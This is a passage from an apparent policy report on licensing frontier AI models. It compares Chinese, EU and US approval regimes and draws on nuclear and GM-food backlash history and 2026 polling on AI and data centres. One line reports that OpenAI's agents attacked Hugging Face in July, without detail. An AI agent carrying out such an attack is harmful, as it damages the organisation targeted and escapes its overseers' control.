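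China's tests also have little to do with the disasters that American supporters of licensing fear. Most of the 31 risks listed in the 2024 document concern forbidden content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's legal rights. A company could pass without showing that its model would not help someone build a biological weapon. China's system therefore bears out Cato's fear that a government would use approval to control speech, although American courts and the First Amendment would make the same system much harder to run in the United States.

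### Europe's rules without a general licence

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, does not require permission to release a general-purpose model. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those whose models may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also notify the European Commission, test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. A few other products, such as some systems that identify people by their faces, need a certificate from an outside body before sale, but most companies with high-risk products can do the assessment themselves.

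The Act is better evidence about writing detailed rules than about licensing. It set general duties and left much of the technical detail to follow-up documents, which were often late.

| Document or duty | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | Still unfinished at the end of 2025 |
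| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | The Commission missed the deadline |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The postponements come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the main duties for high-risk systems would have begun. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that slower competitors could now delay spending.

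In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause, which the Commission publicly refused. Four months later it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The American government was also pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules. But the missing standards were a good reason to wait, since without them companies would have had to obey duties whose technical meaning nobody had settled. These events are equally consistent with regulatory capture and an honest response to a missed deadline.

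The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test models, demand information from developers and order them to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law.

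That last power resembles what Lutnick did to Fable, but the procedure is very different. The Commission must act under a published law, give the developer a chance to respond, and defend its decision before the EU's courts if the developer sues. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision, so a developer could still lose months of sales to a mistaken order.

### Comparing the three

| | United States | China | European Union |
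|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials stop a release in advance? | In practice, yes | Yes | Not for general-purpose models |
| Clarity | Criteria are secret | Pass marks are public, but political judgements are hard to predict | Duties are public, but technical detail came late |
| Speed | Restrictions of 12 and 18 days | Usually several months | No wait before release, but major duties are 12 to 16 months late |
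| Appeal | Weak for export controls and absent for requests | Possible in theory | EU courts |
| Main source of political or industry pressure | The president and leading developers | The Communist Party and foreign-policy disputes | Companies, member states and Washington |

The American restrictions were shorter than the usual wait in China but harder to predict. Two cases are too few to show that they would stay short. If ten developers each wanted to release several models a year, Lutnick could not personally negotiate over every one. He would need staff and a standard procedure, which would bring back some of the delay that informal approval avoided.

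China's system handles far more applications, but its officials mainly check the content of a model's output. Checking whether a model could carry out a cyberattack takes different skills and probably more time, so hundreds of approvals in China do not prove that an American agency could assess catastrophic risk at the same rate.

Anyone drafting an American licence would have to decide what happens if the technical rules are late, as they were in Europe. The EU postponed the duties, so companies could keep selling. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead halt advanced development until the new department was ready. If the EU had barred sales until its standards were finished, whole categories of product would have been off the market for over a year, and companies would have had an even stronger reason to demand weaker standards.

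## When failures of regulation turned the public against a technology

Most complaints about how governments approve AI models have come from developers, lawyers and policy specialists. A bad regulator might also turn the public against the technology. The usual examples are nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food. Public opinion did turn against both, but it is hard to tell how much of this the regulators caused.

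### Four ways a regulator could cause a backlash

The most common argument is that an industry captures its regulator, the regulator overlooks a danger, and the resulting accident discredits the technology as well as the people in charge. The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident gives the strongest support for the first half of this argument.

Delay could cause a different kind of backlash if people learn that officials are withholding something useful. AIDS activists made this complaint about the FDA in 1988, and President Trump made it about reactor licensing in 2025. Both blamed the regulator and wanted more of the technology.

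Regulation itself might also alarm people, because they may infer that something is dangerous if the government requires a licence for it. Opponents of compulsory labels on GM food argued this for years, while supporters replied that a visible safeguard reassures people.

Finally, a regulator that makes arbitrary decisions could lose the trust of all sides. Judging by Conner's and Ball's criticisms of the June restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, a company that gets no reasons for a decision may suspect favouritism, and a citizen who gets none can't tell whether the model was dangerous or is safe now.

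### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear industry and keeping it safe, two duties that conflicted. In the mid-1960s, experts working for the AEC estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill about 45,000 people, but the AEC did not release their work until 1973. At hearings that began in 1972, some AEC specialists testified that they doubted the agency's assumptions about emergency cooling systems. Congress split the AEC in 1974, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another agency.

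The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had an obvious conflict of interest, but it is a doubtful example of capture. The government often wanted reactors more than the electricity companies did, and in 1957 Congress had to limit the companies' liability for accidents to persuade them to build. The AEC would have had a reason to play down the dangers even if no company had lobbied it. An AI agency would face a similar conflict if Congress told it both to license frontier models and to help American developers stay ahead of China.

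The AEC's loss of credibility did not turn most Americans against nuclear power. In June 1976 Californians voted by about two to one against a measure that would have restricted new reactors, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. Opponents had gained better arguments and much publicity, but they could not yet point to a serious accident.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania happened on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open, the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and official studies found no clear effect on people's health.

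The regulator was partly to blame. A valve had stuck open in a similar way at an Ohio reactor in 1977, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission concluded that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. It described an agency that was badly organised and preoccupied with licensing, rather than one controlled by the industry.

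Just before the Three Mile Island accident, a poll by the firm Cambridge found 53 percent in favour of more nuclear plants and 29 percent against, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945–1985*. Afterwards, opponents were in the majority for the first time. The accident is the most likely reason, although *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a cover-up at a reactor, had opened 12 days before it and may also have contributed.

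People turned against building new plants more than against nuclear power as a whole. In a Cambridge poll some years later, about 60 percent of respondents opposed building more plants, but 54 percent thought the country should still use nuclear energy and 73 percent considered it important.

The 1979 Three Mile Island accident is a much weaker explanation for why companies stopped ordering reactors. They ordered 41 in 1973 but only two in 1978, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Slower growth in demand and rising costs had already discouraged companies, and the average construction time had risen from about seven years in 1970 to 12. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey points out that companies later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

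Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. The Wilson Quarterly counts 40 cancellations in the four years before the accident and 61 in the next several years, so the pace did not change much. But fewer orders were left to cancel, so each remaining project may have become more likely to be canceled.

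The accident also led to stricter regulation. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes tougher inspections, safety rules and operator training between 1979 and 1985. These reforms probably made reactors safer, but they also raised the cost of plants already under construction. Nobody can say exactly which cancellations resulted from public fear and which from new rules or falling demand.

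American support for nuclear power has both fallen and risen since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Gallup found 57 percent in favour in 1994. In 2019 Americans were split 49 to 49, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Is There a Future for Nuclear Power in the United States?* In 2025 Gallup found 61 percent in favour. The accident can't explain the fall and recovery after 1994, so later polls are a poor measure of its effect.

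### Fukushima

The case for blaming capture is much stronger in Japan. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. The government ordered more than 146,000 people to leave their homes.

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that owned the plant. The safety regulator, NISA, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the site could cause a total loss of electricity, but NISA did not order TEPCO to act. NISA also told operators they did not need to plan for such a loss, and then asked them to write the justification.

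The power companies' lobbying association resisted new safety rules because they might interrupt the plants' operation or help people who sued. NAIIC called the result "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'". The evidence comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than that for American airlines does. The public clearly had an interest in avoiding a meltdown, the rules stayed weak, and NAIIC used its legal powers to obtain proof that the industry had helped keep them weak.

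NAIIC's chairman also blamed national habits such as deference to authority, and called the Fukushima disaster "Made in Japan". A critic in GEPR (2012), an energy-policy publication, replied that capture is not unique to Japan and that American lobbying is much more intense. If the critic is right, other countries have less reason to think they are immune to it.

NAIIC published its findings on the Fukushima accident in July 2012, more than a year after public opinion had turned, so they can't have started the backlash. People could be frightened by a meltdown without knowing about regulatory capture. Within three months of the accident, Germany's government decided to close all of the country's reactors, even though Japanese regulators had made the mistakes. The evidence is strong that capture contributed to the accident and that the accident caused the backlash, but it is weaker on whether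 people would have reacted differently to an accident under an honest regulator.

The conduct of the regulator, NISA, probably made the backlash worse. In July 2011 another power company, Chubu Electric, disclosed that NISA had asked it in 2007 to arrange for people to ask favourable questions at a public meeting. Such a disclosure gives people a reason to doubt later assurances, even true ones.

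### Japan's slow return to nuclear power

Japan shut down its reactors for inspections and upgrades, and most stayed shut for years. Nuclear output fell from 84.2 percent of capacity in fiscal 1998 to zero in fiscal 2014, according to Japan Today's *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity*. By fiscal 2025 it had recovered to 33.6 percent. Japan had 54 reactors before the 2011 accident. It now has 33 operable reactors, and companies have restarted 15 of them.

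Japan's government returned to supporting nuclear power much faster than the plants reopened. It decided in 2012 to phase out nuclear power but reversed that decision two years later, according to Malay Mail's *Once scarred by Fukushima, Japan bets big on nuclear comeback* (2026). In February 2025 it adopted a plan to make the greatest possible use of nuclear power. In January 2026, TEPCO restarted a reactor for the first time since the Fukushima accident. That reactor, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, had been off for 13 years and 10 months, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026).

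Part of the delay comes from the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA in 2012 and set stricter standards. A review of the ten years after the accident (International House of Japan, 2026) criticises how the regulator works. The regulator meets companies in public to prevent the old secret deals, but companies that have lost the public's trust find it very hard to ask openly for a more efficient rule, so they tend to accept one-sided demands. A country that overcorrects for capture can therefore lose some of the exchange of information that regulation needs.

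Public support has partly recovered. The Asahi newspaper found in February 2026 that 51 percent favoured restarting reactors, up from 28 percent in 2013. Among people aged 18 to 29, many of whom were small children in 2011, support was 66 percent. Supporters first outnumbered opponents in the newspaper's polls in 2023.

A question about using nuclear power more actively got a less favourable answer. 아시아경제's *후쿠시마 원전 폐기 2051년 목표 '회의적'*, an article in a South Korean newspaper, reports that in a postal survey of 1,902 Japanese adults in early 2026, 44 percent approved of the government's policy of doing so and 54 percent disapproved. Some people evidently accept the existing reactors but don't want the country to rely on them more.

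The recovery could also stall. In September 2026 Chubu Electric's president and chairman announced their resignations after the company admitted that it had manipulated earthquake data for years for two reactors at Hamaoka (Japan Today, *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*). The company also withdrew its applications to restart them. According to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), the scandal has revived public distrust. Asahi's February poll may not show the full effect, because it came after the first revelations but before the regulator announced in July that Chubu had tried to hide evidence.

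### Genetically modified food in Europe

GM food seems a better test than nuclear power of whether regulation itself alarms people, because it had no accidents like those that could turn people against nuclear power. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 to May 2004 because enough member governments refused to support approvals, though no law had suspended them. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules for labelling and tracing GM products.

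In imposing the halt, governments were probably responding to public alarm more than creating it. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular public survey, found that opposition to GM food rose in most member states between 1996 and 1999, then steadied by 2002. The surveys were too far apart to show whether most of that rise came before or after the halt began, but there were clear signs of alarm before it. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against GM food, and in early 1998 a British supermarket chain said it would remove GM ingredients from its own products.

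A regulatory failure over beef may have prepared people to distrust GM food. British officials had insisted for years that beef was safe despite BSE, or mad-cow disease. In May 1990 the agriculture minister publicly offered a burger to his young daughter. Then, in March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably given several young people a fatal brain disease. That autumn, GM soya that other officials said was safe began arriving in Europe, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya.

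An official inquiry into BSE reported in 2000 that the British government had believed the risk was remote, and had been so anxious to prevent panic that it reassured people too much. The inquiry found that the government had not lied or put farmers ahead of consumers, so by its account the regulator lost the public's trust without being captured by the industry.

BSE can't fully explain the opposition to GM crops. Austria found its first case of BSE only in December 2001, more than four years after the petition. The first GM crops also mainly helped farmers and offered shoppers little, and environmental groups campaigned hard against them. Americans ate similar crops with much less protest. George Gaskell and other researchers comparing Europe with the United States attributed part of the difference to Americans' greater trust in food regulators, but the United States also had different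 farms, newspapers and campaign groups.

Sales of GM tomato paste in Britain suggest that a label alone is not enough to alarm people. From February 1996, two supermarket chains sold the paste in cans clearly labelled as made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary paste and sold well at first. Sales collapsed only after the wider controversy of 1998 and 1999, although the label had not changed.

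European opposition outlasted the halt. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 61 percent of people disagreed with encouraging GM food and 23 percent agreed. A 2019 survey asked people to choose their main worries about food from a list, and 27 percent chose GM ingredients. That suggests GM food had become a less pressing concern, but the questions are too different to measure a recovery in support.

### Do precautions alarm people or reassure them?

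Experiments can separate the effect of a precaution from the fear that led officials to adopt it. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) did this for mobile-phone radiation in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*. They gave 246 people at an Austrian university a short text about a debate over possible risks, which included an international commission's view that existing exposure limits were adequate. Some also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure as low as possible, placing antennas away from schools and hospitals, or tightening the limits tenfold in some places.

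The people who read about a precaution felt more threatened on average. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time if precautions had no effect. In a second experiment with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in choosing antenna sites. Those who read about it had less trust that officials were protecting public health, but did not feel significantly more threatened.

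The effects were small, as Wiedemann and Schütz acknowledge. Most participants were young, and they answered immediately after reading a few sentences, so the experiments can't show how people react after living with a rule for years. The texts also reported that the existing limits were adequate and then that somebody wanted more protection, so a sensible reader could conclude that somebody doubted the limits were adequate.

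Later research mostly supports this. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, published in 2018, reviews several studies in which precautionary messages made people think the risk was greater. In one of them, though, people became more worried after reading any brochure about the radiation, even a purely technical one, so drawing attention to an unfamiliar danger may worry people as much as the precaution does.

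Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, studied a real law and got the opposite result. On 1 July 2016 Vermont became the only American state to require labels on GM food. A federal law overrode the requirement that month, but many labels stayed on the shelves. The two economists combined surveys of 7,871 people in Vermont and the rest of the country, taken before and after the labels appeared. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most opposition or concern.

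| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Before the labels, average opposition in Vermont was 0.63 points higher than in the rest of the country. Afterwards it was 0.34 points higher, a fall of about 0.28 points, or 7 percent, relative to elsewhere. Kolodinsky and Lusk report a larger fall of 0.59 points, or 19 percent, after allowing for the rising trend in Vermont's opposition before the labels.

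The table also gives reason to be cautious about even the smaller figure. By March 2017, Vermont's average was almost back to its level of three years earlier. Much of the apparent improvement comes from the high reading of March 2016, just before the law took effect, when the argument over labels may have made people more worried than usual. The Vermont survey was also conducted by telephone and asked whether people opposed GM food, while the national survey was online and asked whether people thought GM food was a health hazard. Comparing them is acceptable if the two sets of answers would have moved together without the law, but nobody can be sure that they would have.

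Still, the study is good evidence that the labels did not cause the alarm their opponents had predicted. In Alliance for Science's *Labeling decreases opposition toward GMOs, study finds* (2018), Lusk says he had shared this concern. Wallheimer, writing for Purdue University, reports that Lusk suspected people felt reassured by seeing the label on brands they already trusted. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* also found little sign of alarm in students' food choices, despite their negative attitudes to GM food.

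The results are easier to reconcile if people judge a precaution by what they infer from it. Keeping an antenna away from a school suggests that the antenna might hurt children. People who see a plain label on a familiar food learn that they have probably been eating it for years. A licence might alarm or reassure people, depending on whether they hear mainly that a model is dangerous enough to need permission or that someone independent has checked it. Neither study tested a licence, so they can't show which message would be stronger.

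Officials who try too hard to avoid alarm can do more damage than the alarm would. In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, began to revise its guidelines for nuclear emergencies. NAIIC found that the commission held back on the changes partly because new precautions might worry residents who had repeatedly heard that the plants were safe. Fewer than 15 percent of the evacuees who answered NAIIC's survey had received evacuation training for a nuclear disaster before the Fukushima accident. British officials had made a similar mistake in trying to avoid alarm about beef.

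### Delay and arbitrary decisions

There is less evidence that delay causes a backlash. During the EU's halt on GM crops, the formal complaint to the World Trade Organization came from the United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers were losing sales, while European shoppers had other food to buy.

Delay was easier to notice in Japan. The Japan News reports that TEPCO's customers pay at least 10 percent more for electricity than customers of two companies that have restarted more reactors. Support for restarts has grown while bills have been high, which fits the theory that people lose patience with delay. But the price of imported fuel has also risen and memories of the accident have faded, so delay can't explain all of the growth in support.

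Arbitrary decisions also have mixed effects. In May 2011 Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked Chubu Electric to close the Hamaoka plant because of the earthquake risk. He had no legal power to order the closure, but the company complied and has not run the plant since. Polls found that most people approved.

Two months later, the mayor of Genkai, a town in south-western Japan, agreed to let its reactors restart after a minister assured him they were safe. Kan's government then announced new tests for all reactors, and the mayor, who no longer trusted the government, withdrew his consent. An informal decision can be popular when it addresses a danger people already fear, but it can also make officials' later promises less believable and last much longer than anyone announced.

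### How long the reversals lasted

The dates below are approximate, because pollsters changed their questions and opinion did not move in one direction.

| | Opinion turned | Opinion recovered | Practical effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | 1979 | By 1994, at least for a time | The NRC authorised no new reactor construction from 1979 until 2012, though orders had already collapsed |
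| Nuclear power in Japan | 2011 | 2023, on restarting reactors | 18 of the 33 operable reactors have still not restarted |
| GM food in the EU | Between 1996 and 1999 | Not by 2010; less clear since | No new crops approved for over five years; farmers still grow only one GM crop |

In these cases, public opinion took more than a decade to recover, if it recovered at all. An AI developer could resume business faster than a nuclear company because it can switch a model back on within a day, as Anthropic did with Fable. But laws and habits formed during a backlash can persist after people's fears fade. European supermarkets that had built supply chains without GM ingredients had little reason to change them back.

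An industry can also lose the workers it needs. Japanese universities and colleges admitted 317 students to nuclear courses just before the Fukushima disaster and 177 in 2024, according to Malay Mail. Even though most voters favour restarting reactors, the power companies may struggle to find enough engineers.

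## What the public thinks of AI and its regulation in 2026

About half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI three years before the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Large majorities now want stricter rules. In November, voters rejected data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, almost everywhere they were on the ballot. Politicians have treated these results as a mandate to regulate AI, but the results are weaker evidence of how people would react to a licence.

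### Concern rose in 2023 and then changed parties

The best trend data come from Pew Research Center, which has asked every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The party columns include independents who lean towards that party.

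| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The national figure has hardly moved since, but Democrats have replaced Republicans as the more concerned party. Concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2026, while concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, so part of this shift may reflect opinions of him.

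Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55 percent of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group. Concern among older people mostly stopped rising in 2023. Pew interviewed 3,488 adults for the latest survey, from 22 to 28 June.

Pew's survey ended before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September. In a later poll of 2,545 adults, conducted from 9 to 13 October, 57 percent thought AI was bad for society and 42 percent thought it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When asked about themselves, 50 percent expected AI to be good for them and 49 percent expected it to be bad. The poll used a different question from Pew's, so its results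 can't extend Pew's trend.

### Whom people trust to manage it

Few people trust AI companies. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, according to *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article on the Egyptian news site El Balad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people in a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults tended not to expect the companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves.

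Many Americans also distrust politicians on AI. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

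The main complaint seems to be that the government does too little. In the October poll, two-thirds of respondents, and 54 percent of Republicans, said it wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, while 22 percent said it was doing about the right amount. These figures don't show whether people knew what rules already existed, and even attentive respondents could not have judged the government's testing framework, because it was secret.

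Americans most trust independent experts from outside both government and industry to regulate AI, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research. This seems to support plans that rely on private inspectors, though people who want "independent experts" might not consider inspectors under the FRONTIER Act independent, since each developer would choose and pay its own.

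### Support for rules that have a cost

The table compares questions about rules and speed. It includes a mid-May poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

| Poll | What it asked | Result (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | Which should regulation put first? | Protecting the public 80, promoting innovation 19 |
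| Quinnipiac, autumn | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Yes 86 |
| Quinnipiac, autumn | What should happen to the development of powerful AI while people assess its safety? | Pause 30, slow down 47, continue as now 14, speed up 5 |
| AP-NORC, September | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64, about right 27, too slow 8 |
| Navigator Research, October | Should there be more or less regulation? | More 66, less 12 |

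When Navigator Research asked the same question in December 2025, 60 percent wanted more regulation. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80 percent preferred safety rules even if they slowed development, so most of this support predates the incidents of 2026.

None of these questions describes a licence. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes Quinnipiac's standards as safety benchmarks for the companies' models, but a law could require companies to meet a benchmark before releasing a model or only afterwards. The results on speed are easier to compare with proposals. The pause that 30 percent chose is close to the halt in the Sanders-Casar bill, while the slowdown that 47 percent chose is closer to Amodei's plan.

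Quinnipiac named slower development as the only downside of safety standards, without saying how much slower or what people would lose. Losing ground to China is a more specific downside, and the answers depend on how pollsters bring it up. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. In the CBS survey, most people thought that America must develop AI faster than China and also that development should slow down. They may want America to slow down only if China does too, or they may not have noticed the conflict.

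Slower medical progress has had even less attention. CBS reports some optimism that AI will help with new treatments. In Pew's June survey, people were split on whether AI would make patients healthier, and 60 percent were uncomfortable with its use for tasks like diagnosis (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). People who expect little from medical AI would not feel they were giving up much by delaying it. To measure how a drawback affects support for a rule, a pollster would have to offer half the sample a safety rule and the other half the same rule with, say, a two-year delay to a cancer drug.

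### Votes against data centres

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres, according to a count by the election site Ballotpedia and CNBC. They sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that the Ohio Capital Journal counted 47 measures, of which 44 had gone against data centres and two were still undecided. The totals differ because the two counts include different measures.

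Ohio had 21 of the measures. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the unofficial results. Eleven were bans, most of them on facilities that use more than 25 megawatts. Support ranged from 61 percent in the city of Oregon to 82 percent in Granville, with an average of 73 percent. In the October poll, a similar share of Americans, 72 percent, opposed a new data centre in their community. However, most of the towns that voted were places where someone had proposed a data centre or organised against one, so they were not typical of Ohio.

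Restrictions elsewhere were less final. Voters in Maine approved a 180-day moratorium. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a measure in Kansas that imposes a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Earlier in the year, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose by 2,710 to 1,371 to require a public vote on large tax-funded development districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026).

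The opposition also reached state government. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, promised to stop issuing permits for data centres but lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium on building them. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has proposed a conditional moratorium, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead.

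### What the exit poll measured

Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56 percent. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the 56 percent as covering AI and data centres together. If the question did combine them, voters annoyed by a noisy data centre nearby and voters afraid of superintelligence could have given the same answer.

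CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres mattered to over half of voters but were not their most important issue. This result may not independently support NBC's figure, because NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that one firm surveyed tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations.

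Exit polls cast doubt on an investment analyst's claim to Reuters that the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. CBS News (2026) reports that most voters said inflation had caused them hardship, and that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

A survey of 1,000 adults in August gives some evidence that data centres changed votes. Among people who opposed a local data centre, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't show whether opposition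 to data centres came before support for Democrats, and some Democrats may have turned against data centres because Trump praised them.

### Too little regulation, or too many warnings?

One explanation for the public's hostility is that the government has left AI companies to do as they like. A science teacher in Utah told the Associated Press that Trump's policy was to let the companies "do whatever they want". If so, a credible regulator would calm people. Another is that people are frightened because company leaders and officials keep warning them that AI is dangerous, though Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". In that case, a licence would seem to confirm the danger.

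Neither weak federal rules nor warnings about AI explain Pew's trend well. Both could explain why concern jumped in 2023, when no binding federal rules covered frontier models and Altman was warning the Senate about them. But over the next three years, federal rules stayed weak and the warnings continued, while concern stayed flat. Concern may have risen since June, after the July attack and the September warnings, but Pew has not published later figures.

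Polling by age casts doubt on the first explanation. In October, 65 percent of people under 30 said that AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. If weak rules were the main cause, young people should be especially likely to want regulation. But in the Fox News poll, only 69 percent of voters under 30 thought it urgent for the government to address AI regulation, compared with 84 percent of those aged 65 and over. The two polls are five months apart and the age groups are small, so this is only weak evidence. Navigator Research also found that AI's heaviest users and strongest supporters wanted more regulation, so people who want rules are not always hostile to AI.

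The second explanation fits poorly with what people say they fear. In October, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65 percent saw a high risk to many jobs, but only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, the most dramatic of the warnings. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were worried that future AI could threaten human survival, but its question asked about worry, and people can worry about something without thinking it likely.

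Several other causes could explain some of the hostility without either theory.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills and local damage | In the August survey, 28 percent gave environmental reasons for opposing data centres, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility costs | These are reasons to oppose a building, not a model |
| Jobs | 71 percent expect AI to reduce jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024 | General concern barely rose over the same two years |
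| Security incidents | 73 percent see a high risk of hacking | One poll can't show whether the July attack raised the figure |
| Dislike of the companies | 74 percent have little or no trust in their leaders | People may distrust the leaders because they fear AI |
| Party loyalty | Democrats and Republicans changed places | The national total stayed the same |

The August survey separates these causes best because people explained in their own words why they opposed data centres. Only 13 percent mentioned distrust of AI or its industry. Still, CBS found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Politicians are also connecting opposition to data centres with concern about AI. Crowell & Moring note that William Lawrence, a new congressman from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local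 data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

### Italy and South Korea

Rules may not have a large effect on how people feel about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of adults in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, although Italy was subject to the EU's AI Act and the United States had no comparable law. Italy had also been through something like the Fable shutdown in 2023, when its data-protection authority issued an order against OpenAI, which then withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

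In South Korea, only 16 percent were more concerned than excited. Its parliament had passed a national AI law a few months earlier, but the law had not yet taken effect. South Korea also has a large electronics industry and a different experience of new technology. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that rules calm or alarm people, though it is too crude to rule out a modest effect.

### The missing evidence about licences

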